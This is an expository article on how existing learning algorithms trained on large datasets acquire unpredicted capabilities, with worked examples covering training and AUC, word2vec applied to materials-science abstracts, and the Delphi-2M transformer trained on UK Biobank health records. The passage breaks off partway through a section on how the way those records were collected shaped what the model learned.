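# Unpredicted capabilities from existing algorithms trained on large datasets

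## How a known algorithm is trained on a new dataset

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Much research in the field, and much of its use in other sciences, starts from an existing learning algorithm. Researchers change a published method slightly, train it on a large collection of text, images, medical records or biological sequences, and then usually test the result on one narrow task. The trained system may have other capabilities, meaning things it can do to a measurable standard, whether or not anyone intended them. For example, large language models trained to predict the next word of a text turned out to be able to add three-digit numbers. Such results are possible because the people who run the training specify very little of the finished system.

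### Training and testing

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Its architecture is the layout of those operations, which is fixed before the network learns anything. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters.

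Training sets the parameters by repeated adjustment, usually from random starting values. At each step the program runs a batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes the loss, a number for how badly the network is doing (lower is better). Calculus supplies, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves all of them slightly that way:

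θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the size of the step. A full training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, a language model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word and 0.08 to "that". The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. When the next word is "all", an adjustment that raises its probability to 0.50 lowers the loss to 0.69. Nothing else enters the training objective, the quantity that training improves. The loss is therefore the same whether the network arrives at "all" by matching a stock phrase or by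 some more general route.

A large enough network can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore keep back part of the dataset and score the trained network on that part, which is called a held-out test. This test can miss shortcuts, which are patterns that give right answers in the dataset but are not what the task is about. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a mark in the corner of the image. A network could predict death from the mark and still score well on the held-out test, because the held-out images come from the same hospital and contain the same mark. External validation, a test on data from another hospital or country, reveals the shortcut if the other hospital works differently. Neither test will detect a shortcut based on a practice that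 all hospitals share.

Medical papers in particular tend to report the AUC (area under the curve) for yes-or-no predictions. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives risk scores to seven people. The three who later fall ill have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four who stay well have scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The score of 0.9 is higher than all four healthy scores, while 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than three. The ill person therefore has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one ill and one well person, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

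The AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Halving every score would make accurate risk estimates wrong but leave the AUC unchanged. The AUC also doesn't depend on how rare the condition is. If 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, a test that flags 80% of them and 20% of the healthy flags 8 ill people and 198 healthy ones. Such a test can have a respectable AUC, so when a paper says a network can "predict" a condition from an image, most of the people the network flags may still not have it.

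### Convolutions and attention

Most work in this area uses one of two architectures. The older one, the convolutional network, is used mainly for images. It receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the grid, perhaps three pixels by three, and at each position multiplies the nine values underneath by the filter's nine weights and adds up the products. A high total means that the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. The filter uses the same nine weights across the whole image, so the network does not have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of it. Later layers apply their own filters to the results of earlier ones and respond to textures and then to larger shapes. The designer decides how the filters slide and how the layers are stacked, while training sets the weights, which determine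 the patterns that the filters detect.

The transformer came from machine translation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it around attention, an operation that lets each position in a sequence draw on the others. For every position the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one position with the key of each position, term by term, and adds up the products, which gives one matching score per pair. It divides the scores by the square root of the lists' length, because very large scores would stall training. A function named softmax then turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position's new content is the weighted sum of all the values. In matrix form:

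Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. Take the sentence "The pump failed because its seal had cracked". At the word "its", the weights might come to 0.7 on "pump", 0.2 on "because" and 0.1 on everything else, so that the numbers at "its" now carry mostly information about the pump. Nobody writes those weights in. They follow from parameters that training has adjusted. The original transformer ran eight such operations side by side in each layer, which lets a layer track several relations at once.

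A single attention layer connects any two positions in a sequence, however far apart, while a stack of ordinary convolutions needs more layers as the distance grows. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect transformers to learn long-range connections more easily. A drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence's length. Attention also doesn't account for order by itself, so the designers added a code for position to each item. These operations don't require the items to be words. Delphi-2M, a transformer for health records, takes diagnoses as input instead.

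### Training on data that supply their own answers

People can supply the correct answers for training, as when radiologists label X-rays, but labeling is slow and expensive. Self-supervised training avoids this expense by hiding part of the data and training the model to predict it. In next-token training, the hidden part is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The trained model can also generate text if a program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

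Masked-token training hides some of the tokens in a text and trains a model to predict them from the words on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took a transformer almost identical to the original and trained it this way on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of these with a blank marker, and either replaced each of the others with a random token or left it unchanged, so that the model would not come to depend on a marker that never appears in later use.

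Completing a sentence well can require a lot of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is" and a list of roses, dahlias and peonies that ends in "I was surrounded by". Arithmetic helps with the first and botany with the second, though neither is part of the training objective. They also give "The professor said that", where a model may learn to expect "he". Learning this prejudice lowers the loss in the same way as learning arithmetic. These examples explain how a model could learn so much from such a narrow objective, but finding out what a particular model has learned requires a test.

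Part of what a model learns in training is stored in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, images or other items. In the original transformer, each token's embedding had 512 numbers. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar embeddings. For example, "hard" and "difficult" both appear near "decision" and "steep hill". Linguists had proposed in the 1950s that part of a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it alone.

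Researchers commonly adapt a trained model to a new task by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on a smaller labelled dataset for that task. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT by adding one output layer and letting all the parameters adjust. For a task with three possible labels, this added 2,304 weights to the 110 million parameters of the smaller version of BERT. Starting from the trained model, every result in their paper could be reproduced in at most an hour on one specialised chip. The smaller version averaged 79.6 on a collection of language tasks, compared with 75.1 for OpenAI's GPT, a model of the same size in which each word attends only to earlier words. The two models also had different training objectives, so the gap cannot be attributed to the attention pattern alone. Still, a small change to an existing design beat the best published systems, and the code and trained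 model were free to download.

Some uses need no further training. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user gives a next-token model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Doing a task without training on labelled examples of it is called zero-shot.

A probe tests whether a model's internal numbers contain a particular piece of information, such as the age of the patient in an X-ray. The researcher freezes the model, collects these numbers for many inputs, and trains a small classifier to predict the property from them. If the classifier succeeds on held-out cases, the information was present in the numbers, but the model may not use it. Careful researchers also run the same probe on an untrained network, because a flexible enough classifier can extract a surprising amount of information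 from random processing of the input.

### The research practice and why it spread

Teams usually follow the same routine. They download published code, obtain a dataset from a public archive or an institution such as a hospital, adapt the network's input and output to the data, and report one headline score next to those of earlier systems. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the speed of recent progress to this routine, which relies on shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and public challenges with a fixed measure of success and a leaderboard. Donoho describes machine learning research as fetching such artifacts, modifying some and sharing the result, and calls its papers "highly stereotyped press releases". Donoho also holds that a different technique could have taken deep learning's place if it had won the 2012 image-recognition contest that attracted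 the investment. This claim can't be tested, but the description of the routine is easier to confirm. Because a leaderboard measures only one thing, the routine leaves a system's other capabilities unmeasured.

The case for trying more data before a new algorithm is older than deep learning. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted a better grammar checker and first tested how existing methods performed with far more text. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so no one had to label examples by hand. They trained four standard learners on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem, and tested them on *Wall Street Journal* text after excluding that newspaper from the training set. Accuracy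 rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in data and was still rising at a billion words. For "among" and "between", it rose from 82% with a million words to 90% with a billion. Combining several learners by vote, a popular refinement at the time, improved accuracy with small datasets but reduced it with the largest.

Banko and Brill also let classifiers label extra text themselves, and accuracy improved for a while and then fell. More data helped as long as the labels were correct. The classifiers got better at the one task they were trained for and showed no unexpected capabilities.

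*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 paper by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, points out that speech recognition and translation had advanced further than many easier problems because people transcribe and translate every day, which produces training examples. The paper recommends choosing tasks for which such data already exist, and reports that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. One of its examples is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that fills a hole in a photograph with material from other photographs. The program did poorly with thousands of photographs, but the same algorithm did well with millions. The paper suggests that many tasks have such a threshold, but gives no way to predict where it lies.

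Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built in human knowledge of the subject, but general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook those approaches. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton concluded that people should build in only the means of learning and let the system find the content. The essay lists successes without counting the fields where scale disappointed, and its vision example still relies on convolution, which builds in human knowledge about images. It has nonetheless been very influential as advice on where to direct effort. Developers who follow it have no list of what the system contains, because they didn't put the content in themselves, and Sutton welcomed this consequence.

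That consequence is the main theme of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a long report from Stanford. It introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, that others can adapt to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues described how, over thirty years, AI researchers came to share first their learning algorithms, then their architectures and finally the trained models themselves, specifying less by hand at each stage. Their prime example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor GPT-2. A user could adapt GPT-3 to a new task by describing the task in the prompt, an ability "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". They used "emergence" for any behaviour that arises from training rather than explicit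 design. Later writers mostly use the word more narrowly, for capabilities that appear in larger or longer-trained models but not in smaller ones.

The report shows that heavy reuse of models and unforeseen abilities arrived together, but it gives less reason to think that reuse produces the abilities. More likely, the two are connected because the many users of a model give it far more kinds of input than its builders would have tried, and because, as the report stresses, any defect in the model passes to everything built on it.

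*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that the share of scientific publications that use or customise a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. In 2023, about 60,500 papers used one unmodified and 20,700 customised one. Scientists mostly chose small, openly available models that were at least three years old. These figures leave out teams that train a borrowed architecture from scratch, so they understate how common reuse is.

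### Unpredicted, unexplained and untested

Reports of surprising abilities often fail to distinguish three conditions. A capability is unpredicted if the builders did not foresee it before training. It is unexplained if people have measured it but have no tested explanation of how the system does it. It is untested if nobody has measured it.

An invented example shows how unpredicted, unexplained and untested capabilities differ. A team trains a convolutional network to grade mildew in photographs of vine leaves from five vineyards. The network relies on the white patches, since its grading fails when the team paints over them. A probe trained on the network's activations can also identify the vineyard, which nobody had predicted. The probe's accuracy falls to chance when the coloured tray that each grower used is cropped out, so the trays explain this capability. It was unpredicted, but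 the team has now measured and explained it. The team had also predicted, on an old grower's word, that the network could identify infected leaves two days before any patch appears. It does so with an AUC of 0.80, but no one has found which features of the image it uses, so this capability is unexplained even though it was predicted and measured. Finally, the team expects the network to grade mildew on a second grape variety, because the disease makes the same white patches on it. They have no photographs of that variety, so this capability is untested.

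The range of untested inputs to a general-purpose model is enormous. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) observed that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until someone happens to provide an input that requires them. The paper's example is AI Dungeon, a game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, because GPT-3's other abilities were still there. The paper also noted that overall loss falls predictably as models grow, along curves known as scaling laws, but that particular abilities are less predictable.

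The conditions also require different kinds of evidence. A capability is no longer untested once someone tests it, and an experiment like the one with the painted-over patches can explain it. Whether it was unpredicted depends on what the builders believed before they began, which few papers record. A claim of surprise made after the results are in is weaker evidence than a forecast written before training, and the builders may have been surprised even if their paper doesn't mention it.

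## Word vectors trained on materials-science abstracts

In 2019 a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used materials-science abstracts to train word2vec, a six-year-old algorithm that produces word vectors, also called word embeddings. The group could then use the vectors to identify promising compounds for a use that no abstract had connected with them. Researchers have since worked out much of the mathematics of word2vec, so this capability is unusually well explained.

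### The skip-gram task

Word2vec simplified an existing design. Neural networks that predict words had long produced embeddings as a by-product, but much of their computing time went into a hidden layer between the input and the prediction. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues removed that layer in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) so that they could train the model on far more text, even though it might represent the data less precisely. A few months later, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) reported training on more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine. The computational linguist Church later remarked that word2vec was simple, though neither the first method of its kind nor the best.

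The version called skip-gram trains the model to predict the neighbours of each word of a text in turn. With a window of two words on either side, the correct predictions for "high" in the sentence "Doped chalcogenides show high thermoelectric performance" are "chalcogenides", "show", "thermoelectric" and "performance". Each word has two vectors, one for when it is at the centre of the window and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. The model scores a pair by the dot product of the centre word's vector and the neighbour's context vector, the same operation that attention uses to match queries with keys.

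Turning these scores into probabilities with softmax would require a sum over the whole vocabulary at every step, and a vocabulary can run to millions of words. Negative sampling avoids the sum. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws k random words and trains the model to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. If w is the vector of the centre word, c the context vector of the real neighbour and c₁ to cₖ those of the random words, training raises the quantity

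log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·c₁) + … + log σ(−w·cₖ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. If "high" and "thermoelectric" have a dot product of 2, the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the pair came from the text. Each adjustment raises the dot products of real pairs and lowers those of random ones. The program also skips most occurrences of very common words, which carry little information. At the usual setting it skips a word that makes up 1% of the text about 97% of the time.

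Words with the same neighbours end up with similar vectors even if they never occur together, because training moves them towards the same context vectors.

### Arithmetic with word vectors

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the vectors inside a neural language model trained only to predict words. They found that a relation such as male to female corresponded to a roughly constant difference between vectors. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" was very close to the vector for "queen".

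Made-up vectors of three numbers show how this works. Let Spain be (4, 1, 1), Madrid (4, 1, 3), France (1, 4, 1) and Paris (1, 5, 3). Madrid minus Spain is (0, 0, 2), which here stands for "capital of". Adding it to France gives (1, 4, 3). The program then looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to this result. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paris has a similarity of 0.99, France 0.92 and Madrid 0.65, so the answer is Paris. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and a relation is usually spread over many of them.

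The constant differences were a surprise in the earlier network, but Mikolov and colleagues designed word2vec to preserve them. Analogies were never part of the training objective, but the team used a test of 19,544 analogy questions to compare designs and guide their choice of algorithm. Trained on the same 320 million words, skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning (such as capitals) and 59% of those about grammar (such as plurals), while an older recurrent network correctly answered 9% and 36%. Guessing would score almost nothing, since any word in the vocabulary can be the answer.

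These scores make the vectors look more regular than they are. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) points out that the standard procedure bars the three words in the question from being the answer. Without this rule, the program returned the third word of the question 93% of the time, which is like answering "France" instead of "Paris". This happens because many differences between word vectors are small. If Madrid minus Spain were only (0, 0, 0.2), adding it to France would give a point very close to France. With France barred, the answer would be whichever allowed word was closest to France, and the direction of the difference would hardly matter.

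Linzen measured how much of the score came from this. A program that ignored the first two words and returned the nearest neighbour of the third got 70% of the plurals right. Moving in the direction opposite to the one the analogy requires still got 45% right. Accuracy at naming the state for a US city was 69%, but only 17% for the reversed questions, partly because a state has many cities. Even so, the full method beat the simple substitutes in every category. Its overall accuracy in one set of vectors was 60%, 36 points above the nearest-neighbour program, so the differences between vectors contain information about the relations. Later measurements of the angles similarly showed that differences representing the same relation are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more nearly parallel than those of mismatched pairs.

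The rule that bars words in the question from being returned as answers also undermines some popular demonstrations of prejudice in word vectors. The program cannot return "doctor" for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", so a result of "nurse" is weak evidence of bias.

### Ranking thermoelectric materials

For *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues collected about 3.3 million abstracts from 1922 to 2018 and kept the 1.5 million about inorganic materials. They used ordinary skip-gram, with 15 random words for each real pair and 200 numbers in each vector. Most of their own work went into preparing the text, such as rewriting chemical formulas so that NiFe and Fe50Ni50 counted as the same word. The final vocabulary had about 500,000 entries, including many formulas.

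Word2vec treats a formula such as LiCoO2 as a string of characters with no chemical meaning. LiCoO2 is a cathode material for lithium-ion batteries, and the five materials with the most similar vectors were also lithium-ion cathodes. When the team reduced the vectors of the elements to two dimensions, chemically similar elements clustered together in a layout reminiscent of the periodic table. A small neural network given only the element vectors predicted the formation energies of about 10,000 compounds with an average error of 0.056 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.1 for an earlier study that used hand-crafted descriptions of the elements.

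The team described the method as free of human labelling, which is true of the skip-gram step but not of all the other steps. They labelled about 1,100 abstracts by hand to train the filter that removed irrelevant ones, and they tuned the settings on about 30,000 analogies, half of them about materials. Models trained on all of Wikipedia, which has about ten times more text, did substantially worse on the materials analogies. Banko and Brill's advice to collect more text before improving the algorithm therefore holds only if the additional text is relevant.

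The study became known for a capability discovered after training. Several compounds had vectors close to that of "thermoelectric", although no abstract mentioned them together with that word. A thermoelectric material turns a difference in temperature into electricity. The team decided to test these associations as predictions. They removed every compound that shared an abstract with "thermoelectric" or a related term such as "Seebeck". They then ranked the rest by the dot product of the compound's context vector and the word vector for "thermoelectric", with both scaled to the same length. This ranking uses no analogy arithmetic, so Linzen's criticisms don't apply to it.

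One test used an existing database of power factors, calculated from quantum mechanics for about 48,000 compounds. The power factor indicates how much electrical power a material can deliver from a temperature difference. Of these compounds, 7,663 appeared in the abstracts without any mention of thermoelectricity. The ten that ranked highest had an average power factor of 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared, against 11.5 for all 7,663 and 17.0 for the 1,820 known thermoelectrics in the database. The word vectors were not trained on any of the calculated values, so this is the best evidence that the ranking reflects physical properties and not only the interests of researchers. But ten compounds are a small sample, and the power factor doesn't account for heat conduction, which must be low in a good thermoelectric.

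The team also compared the ranking with laboratory measurements of the power factor for 83 materials. The correlation was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, compared with 0.31 for the quantum-mechanical calculations. The abstracts may well have included reports on these same materials, in which case the vectors reflected results that were already known.

For the historical test, the team trained 18 models, one for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts published before that year. They took the 50 highest-ranked compounds from each model and checked whether later abstracts mentioned them in connection with thermoelectricity. On average, these compounds were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in such an abstract within five years, and three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics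 need.

The five compounds ranked highest by the model trained on abstracts from before 2009 included CuGaTe2, which other researchers reported in 2012 and which is among the best thermoelectrics now known. Researchers suggested two more, ReS2 and CdIn2Te4, as good thermoelectrics eight or nine years after they would have entered the list. Nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019, and both contain toxic or expensive elements.

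When the team searched the literature by hand, they found that 48 of the first 150 predictions from the full set of abstracts had already been studied as thermoelectrics, in papers missing from their collection. This gave them an unplanned check on the model. They also repeated the historical test for photovoltaics, ferroelectrics and topological insulators, with similar results. They did not have to retrain the model for this, only replace "thermoelectric" with another word.

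### Why the ranking works

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, calculated which dot products would make the skip-gram objective as high as possible. For a word w and a neighbour c, the answer is

w·c = log( #(w,c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k

Here #(w,c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) are the numbers of pairs that contain each word, |D| is the number of pairs in the whole text, and k is the number of random words per real pair. The first logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose a text has a million pairs, of which 1,000 have "thermoelectric" at the centre and 2,000 have "chalcogenide" as the neighbour. We would expect two pairs to have both by chance. If there are 40, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is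 about 3.0. With k = 5, whose logarithm is about 1.6, the best dot product is 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4.

A table of these values for every pair of words in a 500,000-word vocabulary would have 250 billion cells. Skip-gram approximates this table as the product of two much smaller ones, the word vectors and the context vectors, which together hold 200 million numbers. Mathematicians call this factorising the table, and skip-gram does it without constructing the full table.

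The formula is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell, and an exact fit would have made the materials predictions impossible. A compound that never appears near "thermoelectric" has a count of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so it would rank at the bottom. But 200 numbers per word are far too few for an exact fit, so the model fills the empty cells according to patterns in the others. CsAgGa2Se4, for example, ranked high because of its association with words such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "photovoltaic applications". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, and nearly all have a band gap. Recommendation systems use the same kind of factorisation to estimate how a customer would rate a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

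Levy and Goldberg didn't establish which of the many possible approximations skip-gram learns, and the choice makes a large difference. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, factorised the table of mutual information directly, using counts from Wikipedia. The resulting vectors solved 8.4% of the standard analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. The direct method mainly fits word pairs that almost never occur, because their values are so extreme.

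To find out what word2vec does instead, Karkada and colleagues replaced its loss with a polynomial that closely matches it when the vectors are small. With suitable weights on the word pairs, the table that this simplified model factorises has the entries

M(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j))

where P(i,j) is how often words i and j occur together and P(i)P(j) is how often they would by chance. A pair that never occurs now has the value −2 instead of minus infinity. Karkada and colleagues showed that training picks up the main directions of variation in this table one at a time, the strongest first. In Wikipedia, the three strongest correspond to biography, government and geography. The simplified model solved 65.1% of the analogies. Vectors computed from the word counts alone, with no training at all, solved 66.3%, and the computation took about ten minutes on a single graphics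 card. Anyone with this theory and the word counts could thus have foretold much of what the model would learn. The theory does assume that each word has one vector instead of two, and one step of the derivation still lacks a full proof.

*Analogies Explained* (2019) used the factorisation to explain why the same relation produces about the same difference between vectors, and derived formulas for the errors. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, proposed a property of language that would keep those errors small. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Changing "man" to "woman" then multiplies the chance of meeting a given neighbour by the same factor as changing "king" to "queen". Logarithms turn equal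 factors into equal differences, so the analogy holds exactly in the model once the vectors have enough dimensions.

The model also explains an odd earlier finding that analogies still work after researchers delete from the data every co-occurrence of the pairs that illustrate them, such as "king" with "queen". With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table. The deletion affects only 256 of those cells, and the others still contain the relation. When Korchinski and colleagues made the same deletion in counts from Wikipedia, accuracy barely fell. The materials ranking similarly recovered an association from indirect evidence when direct evidence was missing. Real vocabularies are less regular than the model, since a word like "bank" has several unrelated meanings. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models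 that predict the next word.

### Whether a ranking is a discovery

Tshitoyan and colleagues concluded that past publications already contain much of the knowledge behind future discoveries. A sceptic could object that the ranking only estimates how likely a compound is to share an abstract with "thermoelectric", which depends on what scientists choose to study. The historical test counted a prediction as a success if someone studied the compound, even if it performed badly. Chemists often try close relatives of materials that already work, so a program could score well by predicting these choices without suggesting anything chemists would have missed. This objection is much stronger against the historical test than against the calculated power factors, which don't depend on anyone's choice of research topic.

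Whether the word "discovery" fits is partly a philosophical question. In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which people use evidence to decide whether to accept it. On this view, whether an idea came from a dream or from word counts has no bearing on whether it is true, so word2vec's lack of physics is no objection. But the ranking alone establishes nothing, and the people who measured CuGaTe2 deserve the credit for showing that it works.

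Larry Laudan later described a further stage, the context of pursuit, in which scientists decide which untested ideas deserve their time. The ranking fits best in this stage. Anubhav Jain, one of the study's leaders, similarly described its use in Berkeley Lab's announcement as finding "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". The ranking should therefore be compared with a shortlist that specialists drew up at the same date. The study compared its lists only with random materials, which are much easier to beat.

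Some evidence for the predictions came from other groups, which reported good thermoelectric behaviour in materials from the team's latest list of 50 while the study was being prepared and reviewed. However, word2vec ignores negation, so an abstract that calls a compound a poor thermoelectric still strengthens the association between the two. The team expected this to matter less in abstracts, which tend to emphasise positive results, than in full papers. For full papers, they suggested models such as BERT, which adjust a word's vector to the sentence around it.

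## A language-model design trained on health records

Since about 2020, several groups have trained transformers on medical records, usually to predict a single condition such as stroke or pancreatic cancer. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, set out to forecast more than a thousand diseases at once. They changed three parts of the GPT-2 architecture and trained the model from scratch on the records of about 400,000 British volunteers. The model, Delphi-2M, forecasts many diseases about as well as specialised risk scores do. It also learned unintended patterns in how the records had been collected.

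### What changed in GPT-2

Delphi-2M's tokens are mostly diagnosis codes from the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes. Each code appears only once in a person's history, at the age of first diagnosis. The model can predict 1,258 tokens: 1,256 diagnoses, death, and a "no event" token. It uses another twelve only as input, mainly for sex, body mass index (BMI), smoking and alcohol.

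The team's first change was to replace GPT-2's code for each token's position with a code for age in days, built from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. GPT-2 numbers the tokens of a text in order, which doesn't capture the time between two neighbouring diagnoses, whether a day or thirty years.

The second change lets the model predict when the next event will come. GPT-2 gives only the probability of each possible next token. Delphi-2M turns the same outputs into rates, written λ, which say how often each event would happen per day if the risk stayed constant. If Λ is the sum of all the rates, the chance that event j comes next is λⱼ/Λ, and the average wait for the next event of any kind is 1/Λ. The first of these formulas is the softmax that GPT-2 already used, so the new part is a second term in the loss that scores the waiting time. For an event j that came after a wait of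 T, the two terms add up to

loss = −log(λⱼ/Λ) − log(Λe^(−ΛT)) = ΛT − log λⱼ

Training thus favours a high rate for the diagnosis that came, and low rates for everything during the time when nothing happened.

One hospital visit can add several codes with the same date and no order among them. GPT-2 already prevents each position from using later ones, and the team's third change extended this block to codes recorded at the same time. Otherwise the model could "predict" diabetic eye disease from a diabetes code entered on the same day.

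The team also added "no event" tokens to each history at random, one every five years on average. The model's formulas hold rates constant between tokens, but a healthy person's rates change between 20 and 40 even if they see no doctor. The added tokens let the model update its rates during such gaps. Much of Delphi-2M's accuracy came from this padding, since an ordinary GPT model trained with it predicted the next diagnosis almost as well as the full model, though it couldn't give absolute rates.

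After trying many model sizes, the team found that about 2 million parameters suited this amount of data. The final model has 2.2 million, far fewer than GPT-2.

### From a history to a forecast

An invented patient shows how the model works. A man's history begins with a token for male at birth, followed by chickenpox at 6 and a series of "no event" tokens. At 44 it has tokens for smoking and a high BMI, at 51 hypertension and high cholesterol on the same day, and at 55 another "no event". Suppose the model then gives these rates, converted from days to years:

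| Possible next event | Rate per year | Chance of coming next |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.06 | 15% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.02 | 5% |
| Death | 0.004 | 1% |
| All other diagnoses | 0.116 | 29% |
| No event | 0.20 | 50% |
| Total | 0.40 | 100% |

The average wait for the next token is 1/0.40, or 2.5 years. The chance of heart disease within a year is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 5.8%. If heart disease occurs after exactly one year, the loss is 0.40 − ln 0.06, or 3.21. Doubling the heart disease rate to 0.12 would reduce that loss to 2.58, but would add 0.06 to the loss for each year without heart disease.

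To generate a possible future, the program uses each event's rate to draw a random waiting time, then keeps the event with the shortest time. If that event is heart disease after 1.3 years, the program adds it to the history at that point, computes new rates and draws again. It repeats these steps to produce a whole life course.

### Accuracy in Britain and Denmark

The data came from UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on 402,799 of them and held back 100,639. On the held-out people, the average AUC was about 0.76. They computed it separately for each sex and within five-year age brackets, so that the higher rate of illness among older people would not inflate the result. The AUC was above 0.5 for 97% of diagnoses.

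Some of these predictions are easy because a diagnosis often comes within weeks of an acute illness or of an earlier diagnosis that a doctor then refines. When the model could use only information from at least ten years before the diagnosis, the average AUC fell to 0.70.

The model forecasts individuals' health much less accurately than the AUC may suggest. The team gave it the histories of about 63,600 people up to the age of 60 and generated one future for each. In the first year, 17% of the generated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. Twenty years later, less than 14% were correct. The generated futures matched the overall disease rates at ages 70 to 75, so they are better suited to planning health services than to predicting what will happen to individuals.

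For external validation, the team applied the model without retraining to 1.93 million Danes, whose records had no information on smoking, alcohol or weight. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a UK Biobank test of the same design, so accuracy fell very little when the model was applied in another country. Both tests left a one-year gap before the year being predicted, so their results are not comparable with the AUC of 0.76.

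Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors use, and it predicted death better than such scores. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. HbA1c has a natural advantage here because doctors also use it to diagnose diabetes. Still, a person's whole history of diagnoses cannot replace a direct measurement that was missing from the model's input.

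### Patterns from how the records were collected

The project aimed to forecast many diseases at once, and the earlier transformers had made success likely. The unintended results came from how UK Biobank assembles its histories from participants' own reports, family doctors, hospitals, and the cancer and death registries. Some people's histories are missing one or more of these sources. A person without hospital records lacks all the diagnoses that usually come from hospitals, so even one hospital diagnosis in a history is a sign that others would have been recorded too.

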